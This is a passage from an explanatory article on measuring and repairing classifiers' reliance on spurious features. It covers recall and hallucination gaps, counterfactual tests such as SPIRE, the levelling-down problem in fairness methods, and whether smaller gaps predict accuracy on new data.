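A small hallucination gap is especially vulnerable to missing labels. If about one in 170 of the COCO photographs in Just Spurious contained an unmarked racket, and the classifier detected these rackets as often as other rackets with people, they would produce the whole 0.5-point gap. Unmarked rackets are likely to be small or partly hidden, so the classifier would probably miss more of them, and it would take more than one in 170 to produce the gap. Checking for them takes fairly little work because only the false positives need review, and the racket classifier produces about 26 of these per 10,000 images.

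### Comparing two models on the same images

To decide whether retraining has changed a gap, one needs the standard error of the change. This can be much smaller than the errors of the two gaps suggest, because both models usually face the same difficult images. For two measurements X and Y:

Var(Y − X) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance is positive when the two measurements tend to be too high or too low together, which makes their difference more precise.

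Suppose the original classifier finds 41 of 100 rackets in Just Main and the retrained one finds 49. If they were tested on separate sets of images, the 8-point improvement would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could easily be chance. If they were tested on the same images, and the retrained classifier found ten rackets the original missed but missed two the original found, the margin would be only about 7 points, because the classifiers agreed on the other 88 images and those don't affect the improvement. If they had disagreed on 60 images instead of 12, the margin would have been about 15 points, and using the same images would not have reduced it.

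To get the standard error of a change in the recall gap, one can calculate the standard error of the change in each subgroup's recall this way, then take the square root of the sum of their squares.

Plumb and colleagues treat differences between training runs the same way. For rackets, SPIRE raised average precision on the balanced distribution by 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.3 across eight runs. The standard error is about 0.5 points, so the average change is not clearly different from zero. But repeated training doesn't account for the choice of test images. If all eight classifiers are tested on the same 30 photographs in Just Main, their accuracies may be close to each other but far from their accuracies on other photographs of that kind.

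Pairing can have the opposite effect on absolute gaps, as *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* points out. Suppose retraining changes a recall gap from 20 points to −20, and the test set happens to contain unusually easy images in Both. Both signed gaps are then too high, perhaps 23 and −17, but the change is still −40. The absolute gaps are 23 and 17, so the gap appears to shrink by 6 points even though its true size hasn't changed.

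## Does a gap prove that the classifier uses the feature?

A gap alone does not prove that the classifier uses the feature, because images with and without the feature also differ in other ways. Rackets without players may be smaller, darker or half hidden, in which case even a classifier that ignored people would miss more of them. Statisticians call this confounding. A better test is to change the feature in an image, keep the rest the same as far as possible, and check whether the prediction changes. For the racket classifier, covering the people changes the prediction 63% of the time. This is strong evidence that the classifier uses them, although the covering itself may cause some of the changes.

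### How difficulty can create or hide a gap

Suppose rackets that look large in a photograph are easier to detect than rackets that look small. The table below shows two invented classifiers, each tested on a different collection.

Classifier A does not use the presence of people to detect rackets. In its test collection, players hold their rackets up to the camera, while most rackets without people lie in the background of cluttered rooms. Classifier B does rely on people, and detects rackets 20 percentage points more often when a person is present, whether the racket looks large or small in the photograph. Most of its test photographs without people come from catalogues, where the racket fills the frame.

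| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Large rackets found, with and without people | 90% and 90% | 90% and 70% |
| Small rackets found, with and without people | 40% and 40% | 50% and 30% |
| Share of rackets that are large in Both | 80% | 25% |
| Share of rackets that are large in Just Main | 20% | 75% |
| Accuracy on Both | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy on Just Main | 50% | 60% |
| Recall gap | 30 points | 0 points |

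Classifier A has a large recall gap without any reliance on people, and classifier B has no gap despite relying on them.

A little algebra separates the two effects. Let d be a level of difficulty, such as large or small. Let w_B(d) and w_J(d) be the shares of Both and Just Main at that level, and let a_B(d) and a_J(d) be the classifier's accuracies there. Then:

Recall gap = Σ w_B(d) [a_B(d) − a_J(d)] + Σ [w_B(d) − w_J(d)] a_J(d)

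The first sum compares images of equal difficulty, and the second reflects the different mix of easy and hard images. The sums are 0 and 30 for classifier A, and 20 and −20 for classifier B, all in points.

Anyone who has recorded the size of each racket can calculate both sums. But the subgroups may also differ in blur, lighting and viewing angle, and nobody records everything that makes an image hard to classify.

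The hallucination gap has the same problem. Photographs of people probably contain more baseball bats than photographs without people. A classifier that sometimes mistook bats for rackets would then have a positive hallucination gap even if it ignored people.

### Human annotators as a baseline

One way to estimate how much of a gap comes from difficulty is to measure the same gap in humans. Mikula and colleagues did this for their question-answering models, using test questions from SQuAD, where three annotators had answered each question. The researchers scored the annotators against one another, measured the gap between the two groups of questions each time, and took the smallest as the human gap.

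Humans had a considerable accuracy gap for only one suspected shortcut, answer length. Mikula and colleagues suggest that this is because it is harder to decide exactly where a long answer begins and ends. Most of the models had a similar gap, so their lower accuracy on long answers is poor evidence that they use answer length as a shortcut. For the same reason, Mikula and colleagues consider reducing a model's gap meaningful only until it reaches the human level.

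The human baseline can also understate how much an object's size affects a classifier. People may find 99% of large rackets and 98% of small ones, a gap close to zero, while size causes a classifier's accuracy to fall from 90% to 40%. Taking the smallest gap among the annotators also keeps the baseline low.

T0, a language model trained on many tasks but not on SQuAD, was affected by the suspected shortcuts even more than models trained on SQuAD were. It may have learned the same shortcuts from other data, or some of the questions may be harder for language models in a way that doesn't affect people. We can't tell from the human baseline which explanation is right.

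### Removing the feature from the same image

The counterfactual test avoids comparing different photographs. Plumb and colleagues use it in SPIRE to find out which objects a classifier relies on. For rackets and people, it works as follows:

1. Take photographs from Both and record the classifier's prediction for each.
2. Cover the people with a grey box, leaving the racket visible.
3. Run the classifier on the edited photographs.
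4. Calculate the share of photographs for which the prediction changed.

The result for rackets was 63%. Both versions of a photograph show the same racket at the same size and in the same light, so none of these can explain the change.

The test can also reveal reliance that is easy to miss in a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the classifier's score. When Plumb and colleagues removed the player from a photograph, the classifier no longer detected the racket, but it still detected a racket when they removed the racket instead. The photograph's saliency map could suggest that the player had no effect on the classifier's output.

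A prediction could change because of the grey box rather than the missing people. To check this, Plumb and colleagues looked at how often covering an object changed the prediction across the roughly 2,700 pairs they searched. The mean was 10.0% and the median 7.7%, but the 29 pairs they identified all reached at least 40%, so grey boxes alone are unlikely to explain those results.

This check is imperfect because a player often fills much of a photograph, while many other objects are small. A large grey box might change more predictions than an average-sized one, whatever it covers. Covering an equally large area of background in the same photographs would be a better control.

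The gaps in unedited photographs provide separate evidence, because for the 29 pairs their signs generally matched those of the correlations between the objects in the training data. Grey boxes can't have caused this match, because the photographs had none. Difficulty could have caused some of the gaps, but there is no obvious reason it would make their signs match.

We can also compare the two kinds of evidence for rackets. Suppose the classifier found 86.6% of the rackets in the photographs used for the removal test, as it did in Both. If 63% of its predictions then changed, it must have found between 24% and 50% of the rackets in the edited versions, depending on how many predictions changed from no to yes. In natural photographs without people, it found 41.2%, which is within that range.

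Plumb and colleagues point out that the test may miss some pairs of objects that seldom appear together, because it uses only images that contain both. It also can't detect false positives, since every image contains the target. They therefore also checked retrained models by editing images from all four subgroups. For instance, adding a person to a photograph from Neither shows whether a person's presence can make the classifier report a racket that isn't there.

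### When edited images mislead

A model trained on edited images can learn to recognise the edits, so it can pass the removal test without changing how it treats natural photographs. Plumb and colleagues therefore left out each model's results on any kind of edit it had seen in training. SPIRE trains on images edited with grey boxes, so they tested it with in-painting, in which another model replaces the object with plausible background. They still gave results on edited images less weight than the gaps and average precision on natural photographs.

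Such edits are a problem when they produce images unlike anything in the model's training data. Hosseini and colleagues had this problem when they deleted the target object and kept the rest of the image. A multimodal model divides an image into patches and converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers. They dropped the object's tokens, then asked the model whether the object was there. The table compares the rate of false yes answers for these edited COCO images with the rate for unedited images that never contained the object.

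| | Unedited, with cue | Unedited, without cue | Object deleted, with cue | Object deleted, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 13.5% | 1.8% | 35.3% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 18.1% | 3.8% | 34.8% | 15.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.8% | 2.7% | 40.0% | 16.4% |

All three models gave far more false answers after the deletion. Hosseini and colleagues think this is probably because the images are so unusual. The deletion may also leave clues, such as a shadow or a hand closed around a missing handle.

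Even so, each model's rate was more than twice as high with the cue as without it. The difference can't be due to how clearly the object was visible, because the object had been removed. However, the images with and without the cue are different photographs, so something else in them could be responsible. Deleting the cue from the same photographs as well would show its effect more directly.

Image generators can produce more natural-looking edits. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a tool that uses a generator trained on the same kind of images as the classifier. Detect changes one of the generator's internal settings at a time, such as one that controls eyebrows or sunlight. A vision-language model then judges whether the changed feature is relevant to the task. Detect marks the feature as spurious if it is irrelevant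 but the classifier's score has shifted by more than a set amount.

In one example, changing the eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight made a classifier less confident about whether a person was wearing glasses, and sometimes reversed its answer. Chen and colleagues found dependencies like these in highly accurate models, and they varied with the type of model in ways that accuracy figures would not have revealed. Fully fine-tuned convolutional networks tended to rely on local cues, such as traits that often occur together, while transformers trained with weaker supervision tended to rely on features of the whole image, such as its surroundings.

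The generator's settings don't separate features perfectly, though, so even a realistic edit to the glasses may also slightly alter the eyebrows or the shading around them.

### Rewriting text

A text classifier needs a different kind of edit, because deleting a word can change the meaning of a sentence. Ravuru and Srivastava begin with a comparison much like the hallucination gap. For a pattern associated with the label "contradiction", such as negation, they take examples with a different correct label and check whether the model predicts "contradiction" more often for those that contain the pattern. They treat a difference only as a reason for further testing, since other properties of the examples could explain it.

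The further test has four steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern with as few changes as possible.
2. A program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the meaning is the same.
3. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback on what went wrong.
4. The classifier processes both versions, and Ravuru and Srivastava measure the change in the probability it gives to the associated label.

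They conclude that the classifier uses the pattern if this probability falls on average by more than a small minimum and the fall is statistically significant. Nine of the ten patterns passed this test for BERT, and six passed for RoBERTa. For three of the patterns that BERT used, RoBERTa's probability changed by less than 3 percentage points, and the confidence intervals included zero.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the method where they expected to find nothing. In two collections of film reviews, they identified words that strongly predicted whether a review was favourable, and thirteen of these occurred often enough to test. Removing them lowered the probability of the associated label by less than one percentage point on average, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

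They consider this the right result, because words that express an opinion are part of what the task measures. But the rewritten reviews had to express the same opinion in other words, so the experiment shows only that the classifier didn't depend on those particular words. It may still rely on opinion words in general.

The rewriting also has weaknesses. When an example contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each contributes. For a BERT classifier of toxic comments, ten patterns passed the test when GPT-4o removed them together, but only nine when it removed one at a time. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 still had the correct label. For the other six, the classifier might have been right to change its prediction.

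### Changing what the model encodes

Covering an object or rewriting a sentence doesn't help when the suspected feature is a patient's age. Researchers can instead examine or alter the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an image before making its final decision.

Showing that the representation contains the feature doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. According to *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical imaging, simple classifiers can often recover sensitive attributes from a representation. But the model may not use them in its decision.

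Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, go a step further by removing an attribute from the representation and measuring how accuracy changes. They average the representations of images with the attribute and of those without it. The line between the two averages gives a direction w, scaled to length 1. They then subtract each representation's component along that direction:

z̃ = z − (z · w) w

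Here z is the original representation and z̃ is the edited one. The "AblGap" is the absolute difference between the two groups' drops in accuracy.

Because the AblGap is an absolute value, it can't show whether the attribute was helping or interfering. Suppose the removal lowers accuracy by 20 points for images with the attribute and doesn't affect the others. The AblGap is 20 points, and the classifier was apparently using the attribute to get those images right. If the removal instead raises accuracy by 20 points for the same images, the AblGap is still 20 points, although the attribute was apparently lowering accuracy.

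For one hair-colour classifier, the AblGap was 55.5 points, but Deng and colleagues did not publish the change for each group. An absolute recall gap is ambiguous in the same way.

Even the signed changes would not prove that the classifier uses the attribute, because the direction can also contain information about the label. Rackets are much more common in COCO photographs of people than in photographs without people. The average photograph of people therefore contains slightly more evidence of a racket, and subtracting the "people" direction could remove some of that evidence too.

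Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, take a different approach. They vary how strongly a model encodes an attribute and check whether the gaps in its error rates vary too. In their main example, a model looks for effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, and the suspected shortcut is the patient's age. The test works as follows:

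1. Train a network to predict both effusion and age from a shared representation. Adjust the influence of the age task so that training either strengthens or suppresses information about age.
2. Repeat this with 25 settings and five random starting points for each, which gives 125 models.
3. Freeze each model's representation and train a new predictor of age on it. The larger this predictor's average error, the less information about age the representation contains.
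4. Measure how steeply each model's true positive rate and false positive rate change with age, and average the absolute values of the two slopes. This is a version of the two gaps for an attribute that varies continuously.
5. Leave out models that are poor at detecting effusion, and calculate the correlation between the age error and the average slope across the rest.

If the models use age as a shortcut, those with less information about it should have smaller gaps, so the correlation should be negative. Brown and colleagues tried this on the original training data and on two altered versions:

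| Training data | Average age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | yes |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | yes |
| Balanced | close to zero | 0.12 | no |

The test showed the strongest sign of a shortcut where Brown and colleagues had deliberately made age more predictive, and no sign where they had removed the age difference.

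The same experiment confirms that encoding an attribute is different from using it. Brown and colleagues compared models whose representations predicted age about equally well, with average errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in the models trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

The method shows whether a shortcut is present but not how large its effect is. It also requires retraining the model many times. The results are unreliable if the retraining doesn't change the encoding much or if some subgroups are too small to measure the gaps well.

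Brown and colleagues also found a gap that a shortcut did not seem to explain. A model for diagnosing skin conditions was considerably more likely to miss acne in older patients. Age was a plausible shortcut, because patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others and the model encoded age strongly. But the correlation between age error and the gap was only −0.18 and not statistically significant. Brown and colleagues suggest that such gaps can have other causes, such as a condition that looks different in some patients, or lower-quality labels and images for some groups.

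However, −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data, so the acne result is better read as inconclusive about whether the model uses age.

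## Does a smaller gap mean a better classifier?

A smaller gap doesn't always mean a better classifier, because a gap can shrink when the classifier becomes more accurate on its weaker subgroup or less accurate on its stronger one. When Plumb and colleagues retrained classifiers with SPIRE, the gaps shrank and average precision on the balanced distribution rose. Other methods have shrunk gaps while making the classifier worse. Readers therefore need to interpret a gap alongside measures of accuracy and false positives.

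### Two ways to close a gap

Suppose a classifier finds the object in 90% of the images in Both and 60% of those in Just Main. The table shows two possible results of retraining it. Balanced recall is the mean of the two accuracies.

| | Original | Retrained, version 1 | Retrained, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Both | 90% | 60% | 85% |
| Accuracy on Just Main | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Recall gap | 30 points | 0 points | 15 points |
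| Balanced recall | 75% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Recall if 90% of images with the object contain the feature | 87% | 60% | 83.5% |

Version 1 has no gap, but it is worse on Both and no better on Just Main. If half of all images contain the object and false positives stay the same, its accuracy on the balanced distribution is 7.5 points lower than the original's. Version 2 still has half the original gap, but its accuracy on the balanced distribution is 1.25 points higher than the original's.

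Plumb and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical method that lowers accuracy on the stronger subgroups until it matches accuracy on the weaker ones. Real methods usually lose some accuracy where the spurious feature helps and gain some where it misleads, so whether the classifier improves depends on the size of the loss and the gain.

Balanced recall and the recall gap together determine both accuracies:

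Acc(Both) = balanced recall + ½ × recall gap

Acc(Just Main) = balanced recall − ½ × recall gap

So the change in accuracy on Just Main equals the change in balanced recall plus half the reduction in the gap. In version 1, balanced recall fell by 15 points and the gap by 30, so accuracy on Just Main did not change. In version 2, balanced recall rose by 2.5 points and the gap fell by 15, so accuracy on Just Main rose by 10 points.

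Whether version 2 is better than the original also depends on the images it has to classify. It loses 5 points on Both and gains 10 on Just Main, so its overall recall is higher only if fewer than two-thirds of the images with the object also contain the feature. In COCO, 99% of the racket photographs contain people, so a racket classifier that loses 1 point on Both would have to gain 99 points on Just Main to keep the same overall recall. A method that makes a racket classifier rely less on people will therefore tend to score slightly worse on COCO's own test set.

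### How SPIRE repairs a classifier

SPIRE retrains the classifier on the original photographs plus edited copies, so that the object becomes equally likely with and without the spurious feature. For rackets, it covers the people in some photographs from Both, which adds copies to Just Main, and covers the racket in an equal number, which adds copies to Just Spurious. With the subgroup sizes per 10,000 COCO images, the number δ of each kind of copy solves:

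297 / (297 + 5,103 + δ) = (3 + δ) / (3 + 4,597 + δ)

The left side is the share of images with people that also contain a racket, and the right side is the same share for images without people. The solution is about 252, so Just Main grows from 3 images to 255, and about 5.3% of the images contain a racket whether or not people are present. Half of the edited copies contain a racket, which keeps the grey boxes from predicting the label.

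Too many edited images could make the classifier worse on natural ones. In the COCO test, Plumb and colleagues therefore tried between 10% and 100% of this number, and they retrained only the network's final layer.

Four tests compared SPIRE with Feature Splitting, the method from Singh and colleagues. The table leaves out Feature Splitting's results for the 29 COCO pairs, where its mean and median effects on the gaps had opposite signs. "Balanced AP" and "original AP" are average precision on the balanced and original distributions.

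| Test and method | Average recall gap | Average hallucination gap | Balanced AP | Original AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 COCO pairs, SPIRE | −14.2% | −28.1% | 46.2 → 47.3 | 64.1 → 63.7 |
| Runways and streets, SPIRE | −82.1% | −75.5% | 48.9 → 83.2 | 95.0 → 92.8 |
| Runways and streets, Feature Splitting | −11.5% | +3.7% | 48.9 → 47.8 | 95.0 → 93.7 |
| Rackets, SPIRE | −31.3% | −27.3% | 79.9 → 80.5 | 93.9 → 92.9 |
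| Rackets, SPIRE-R | −9.1% | −44.9% | 79.9 → 81.0 | 93.9 → 94.0 |
| Rackets, Feature Splitting | −10.4% | −22.3% | 79.9 → 80.7 | 93.9 → 92.9 |
| Skin lesions, SPIRE-EM | −20.5% | −39.0% | 71.0 → 76.4 | 78.3 → 78.8 |
| Skin lesions, Feature Splitting | −31.3% | −61.0% | 71.0 → 68.0 | 78.3 → 70.7 |

The first row comes from retraining one classifier for all 29 pairs at once. Balanced AP rises by 1.1 points, which is small but well outside the variation between training runs, since the standard error over eight runs is about 0.2. Performance on the original data falls by 0.4 points, as one would expect when a classifier no longer uses a helpful cue.

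The averages hide cases where one measure improved and another didn't. SPIRE shrank the average recall gap for 24 of the 29 pairs but raised balanced AP for only 21, so for at least three pairs the recall gap shrank without any gain in balanced AP.

In the second test, a classifier had to tell photographs whose captions mentioned a runway from those whose captions mentioned a street. It relied on airplanes, and covering them changed its answer for 50.7% of the runway photographs. Covering an object can't turn a runway into a street, so SPIRE used a simpler rule. It covered the airplanes in every photograph that had them and pasted airplanes into all the others. The gaps and balanced AP clearly agreed in this test. Most of both gaps closed and balanced AP rose by 34.3 points, though performance on the original data fell by 2.2 points.

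### When the gaps and performance disagree

In the skin lesion test, choosing between the methods by the gaps alone would have meant picking the one that made the classifier worse. Feature Splitting reduced both gaps by more than SPIRE did, but it lowered balanced AP by 3 points, while SPIRE raised it by 5.4.

This test needs some caution because Plumb and colleagues had to calculate both the recall gap and balanced AP using edited images. The hallucination gap and original AP didn't depend on those images, and they support the same conclusion. Feature Splitting reduced the hallucination gap by 61% but also lowered original AP by 7.6 points, whereas SPIRE hardly changed original AP. The SPIRE variant in this test, SPIRE-EM, also had to find the coloured stickers that the classifier relied on, which it did by grouping patches of each image by colour.

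The racket test evaluated whether SPIRE could work without object outlines. The variant SPIRE-R requires only a label for whether each photograph contains a person. It trains a simple classifier to detect people from the network's internal representation, then shifts each representation until that classifier's prediction flips, which in effect adds or removes a person. SPIRE-R had the highest balanced AP of the three methods but reduced the average recall gap the least.

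However, the three methods' balanced AP scores lie within half a point of each other, with standard errors of about 0.5 to 0.8 points, so the test can't establish which method is best. Ordinary SPIRE cut the average recall gap by more than three times as much as SPIRE-R but had no detectable advantage in balanced AP. SPIRE-R's larger cut in the hallucination gap may have made up for its smaller cut in the recall gap, since false positives lower precision.

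Plumb and colleagues also tested five earlier repair methods in controlled COCO experiments, where they varied how strongly two objects were correlated. Only two methods substantially shrank the gaps, including one from Shetty and colleagues that removes objects from training images at random. Both lowered balanced accuracy except when the two objects nearly always appeared together.

Randomly removing objects does not make the object and the feature independent. For example, if the object appears in 90% of the images with the feature and 10% of those without it in a training set of 200 images, random removal changes these rates to 62% and 33%. SPIRE's edits bring both rates to 50%.

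Mikula and colleagues found a similar conflict in question-answering models. A method called LearnedMixin reduced the models' accuracy gaps the most on average, but the smaller gaps often came with lower accuracy on the ordinary test questions. LearnedMixin trains a model together with a second one designed to use the shortcut, so that the first has to learn what the shortcut can't explain. Repeating the rarer kind of question in the training data was less effective, but it was the only method that reduced the targeted gap every time.

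They also found that narrowing one gap can widen others, which reporting only the targeted gap would not show. Where each method worked best on its intended shortcut, the model's gaps for the other shortcuts grew slightly on average.

### Levelling down

Philosophers who raise the levelling-down objection argue that reducing inequality is no improvement if it is done only by lowering one group to the level of another. Researchers in fair machine learning have taken up the objection because their usual measures, such as the recall gap, compare groups without showing how well any of them does.

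*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of existing fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, comparing men with women. Most of the methods improved the standard fairness measures, but all of them lowered accuracy for both groups. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell further for the group that had started out higher.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a large network can learn to classify nearly all its training images correctly. Its gaps on the training data are then almost zero, so a training rule that demands equal accuracy has little to correct. To see where the gap on new images comes from, they split the error for each group into label noise N, bias B (systematic error that remains even in training) and variance V (extra error from generalising imperfectly to new images). For groups 1 and 2, the gap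 is:

Gap = |(N₁ + B₁ + V₁) − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)| ≈ |V₁ − V₂|

The approximation holds because N and B are close to zero for such networks. A fairness method can shrink what remains by helping the network generalise to the weaker group, which is difficult, or by making the network worse at everything.

Zietlow and colleagues used an image generator to blend similar photographs into new ones, making more for whichever group the classifier was currently worst at. With 10,000 training photographs, this raised average accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%, and accuracy for the gender it classified less accurately from 85.7% to 85.9%. The classifier became slightly more accurate even though the gap in recall between men and women widened from 23.2 points to 25.0.

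The example is not clear-cut, because the gap is in recall and the improvement is in accuracy. In a related experiment, the same kind of training raised accuracy but lowered recall. Someone who cares mainly about missed cases might reasonably prefer the original classifier.

The results were different when the photographs were divided by label as well as gender, which gives four subgroups like Both, Just Main, Just Spurious and Neither. With 160,000 training photographs, accuracy on the worst subgroup rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the difference in recall fell from 22.0 points to 12.3, but average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. SPIRE also improves results on the weak subgroup while making them slightly worse overall.

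*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) objects to defining fairness as shrinking the gap between groups while losing as little accuracy as possible. For example, a hospital screening for cancer could equalise recall between two groups of patients by missing more cancers in the group it had served better, which would benefit nobody. The paper instead proposes "levelling up", which means setting a minimum rate, such as a minimum recall, that the system must reach for every group.

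Levelling down can also happen outside the laboratory. Under a legal settlement, Meta had to reduce the difference between the people who see certain ads and the people eligible to see them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced the difference but also made the ads more expensive to deliver, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement included no measures to prevent this.

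*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "levelling up" leaves open which quantity has to reach the minimum. It also warns that a rule that seems to protect the worst-off can still level down. If a rule requires groups to have equal shares of members above some threshold, one way to comply is to lower the share in every group. Requiring both equality and a minimum prevents this. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives each group its own minimum, which makes it impossible to level down the better-off group.

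For spurious features, requiring a minimum accuracy for every subgroup may be too strict. A rule that every subgroup must keep at least its original accuracy would correctly reject version 1 in the first table, but it would also reject version 2, which lost 5 points on Both. A classifier that stops using people to find rackets will usually miss some blurred rackets that it used to guess correctly. Accuracy on photographs with people doesn't need to be preserved for its own sake, so this loss matters only through its effect on overall accuracy. If the spurious feature is a patient's sex or age, however, the loss also matters because it falls on particular people.

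Sometimes equality is itself the aim. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) mentions legal rules that require similar outcomes across groups, and systems where no group is doing badly and the goal is to check that all are treated alike. A smaller gap is then an improvement in itself, though any accuracy lost in achieving it still matters.

### Better worst-group accuracy, worse precision

One response to levelling down is to report worst-group accuracy, as Zietlow and colleagues recommend. In the first table, this is 60% for the original, 60% for version 1 and 70% for version 2, so version 1 doesn't score higher for closing the gap. But it doesn't score lower for losing 30 points on Both either, and a classifier can sometimes raise its worst-group accuracy by answering yes too often.

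Suppose someone lowers the racket classifier's threshold, with the following invented results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Both | 86.6% | 95% |
| Accuracy on Just Main | 41.2% | 70% |
| Accuracy on Just Spurious | 99.5% | 95% |
| Accuracy on Neither | 100% | 99% |
| Recall gap | 45.4 points | 25 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 41.2% | 70% |
| Precision on COCO | 91% | 49% |

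The recall gap has nearly halved and worst-group accuracy has risen by almost 29 points. But the classifier now wrongly predicts a racket in about 301 of every 10,000 photographs, up from 25.5, and more than half of its positive predictions are wrong. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reflect this because it ignores subgroup sizes, so a 5% error rate on Just Spurious has no effect on it when the error rate on Just Main is 30%.

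Yang and colleagues found this trade-off in real models, after training over 10,000 of them with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. On the datasets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, with a strong and roughly linear relationship. Worst-group accuracy did rise with accuracy on a test set with equally large groups, so it is a reasonable guide to accuracy on such a test set. Yang and colleagues explain that worst-group accuracy is essentially a measure of recall, and warn that a model that scores well on it could still have poor precision in medical diagnosis.

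More recent work found a similar limitation with another measure of reliability. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels meant to contain the correct one at a stated rate. An ordinary model's sets contained the correct label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of those in its worst group. This difference depended far more on how they turned the model's scores into sets than on whether they trained it for better worst-group accuracy. Giving each group its own threshold closed most of the difference under every training method they tried.

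Separate thresholds changed neither the model nor its scores, so a gap can shrink even when the model relies on the spurious feature as much as before. For example, one could lower the racket classifier's threshold only for photographs without people until it found 86.6% of the rackets in them. The recall gap would disappear, but the scores would depend on people exactly as before, and the program would now also use the presence of people directly to choose a threshold. False positives in Neither would probably increase.

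### What to report with a gap

Balanced recall is the most useful metric to report alongside the recall gap, because the two together give the accuracy on Both and on Just Main. Mikula and colleagues instead report accuracy on the weaker subgroup, which serves the same purpose. If the gap shrinks while that accuracy stays the same, accuracy on the stronger subgroup has fallen.

Neither figure measures extra false positives, so a report also needs the hallucination gap and precision. Precision should reflect how common the object and the feature will be where people use the classifier. If nobody knows those frequencies yet, balanced AP is a reasonable substitute. Original AP shows how much performance the repair loses if the data never change.

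When these measures disagree, the gap should usually count for less than performance on the balanced distribution, unless equality between the subgroups is a goal in itself. Plumb and colleagues judged the skin lesion results this way, concluding that Feature Splitting's loss of average precision outweighed its smaller gaps.

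## Do the gaps predict accuracy on new data?

The recall gap and the hallucination gap predict how accuracy will change if the new data differ from the old only in subgroup sizes. Most new data also differ in other ways, and the evidence for those cases is mixed. Retraining that shrank the gaps helped a classifier recognise objects in unusual settings, but some question-answering models improved on a new dataset while relying more on a shortcut. Many test datasets contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model has stopped using those shortcuts.

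### What can change besides subgroup sizes

Let πₖ be the size of subgroup k in the original data and aₖ the classifier's accuracy on it, and let π′ₖ and a′ₖ be the same quantities in the new data. The change in overall accuracy is the sum of two effects:

Size effect = Σₖ (π′ₖ − πₖ) aₖ

Content effect = Σₖ π′ₖ (a′ₖ − aₖ)

The reweighting formula gives the size effect exactly. The content effect comes from changes in accuracy within the subgroups, which nobody can calculate from the original test results.

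Suppose half the racket photographs in a new collection show no people. If accuracy within each subgroup stayed the same, recall would be 64%. But if the photographs without people came from a catalogue where every racket fills the frame, the classifier might find 80% of the rackets in those photographs instead of 41.2%, and overall recall would be about 83%. If those photographs instead showed rackets hanging in crowded rows and the classifier found only 20% of them, overall recall would be about 53%.

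*OoD Bench* (2022) separates these two kinds of change. In a diversity shift, as *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) defines it, the test data come from a region of the input space that the training data didn't cover, while the process that generates the data stays the same. In a correlation shift, the spurious correlations in the training data change or reverse. The gaps measure a classifier's sensitivity to one particular correlation shift and provide little information about diversity shifts.

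Other spurious features can cause a content effect. A new collection might show people in the same share of racket photographs as COCO but contain far fewer tennis courts, which are another likely cue. The classifier might then miss more rackets in photographs both with and without people, and the recall gap for people would not have predicted this drop.

A classifier with a subgroup gap can also be accurate on new data if the shortcut still works there. If nearly all the racket photographs in a new collection contain people, as in COCO, high accuracy on them isn't evidence that the classifier no longer relies on people to identify rackets.

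### Objects in unusual settings

Plumb and colleagues provide the best evidence that smaller gaps go with better results on new photographs. They tested their classifiers, without further training, on UnRel and SpatialSense, two datasets of pictures collected to show objects in unusual contexts. They scored only the kinds of object for which they had found a spurious feature in COCO. The table gives mean average precision, with the standard deviation of the change across eight training runs in brackets.

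| | UnRel | SpatialSense |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 38.9 | 20.3 |
| SPIRE | 41.3 (1.3) | 20.7 (0.5) |
| Feature Splitting | 39.6 (2.1) | 18.6 (0.3) |

SPIRE's gain of 2.4 points on UnRel is much larger than the variation between runs. Its gain of 0.4 points on SpatialSense is smaller than one standard deviation. Averaging over eight runs reduces the standard error to about 0.2 points, so the gain may be real, but the evidence is borderline. Feature Splitting, which had inconsistent effects on the gaps in COCO, made no clear difference on UnRel and clearly did worse on SpatialSense.

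Plumb and colleagues compare this with Taori and colleagues' (2020) large meta-analysis of robustness methods, in which only methods that trained on several orders of magnitude more data consistently helped. Taori and colleagues also count a gain in robustness as real only if better performance on the original data can't explain it. SPIRE meets this condition because its score on COCO fell slightly.

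The result matches what the gaps would predict, but it is a weak test of their predictive value because it compares only three classifiers on two datasets. SPIRE also raised average precision on the balanced distribution, and that increase might have predicted the improvement just as well.

### Better answers with more reliance on a shortcut

Question-answering models provide a harder test because researchers can compare many models and several datasets. Mikula and colleagues trained models on SQuAD, measured their accuracy gaps for several suspected shortcuts, and tested them on three other datasets. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one.

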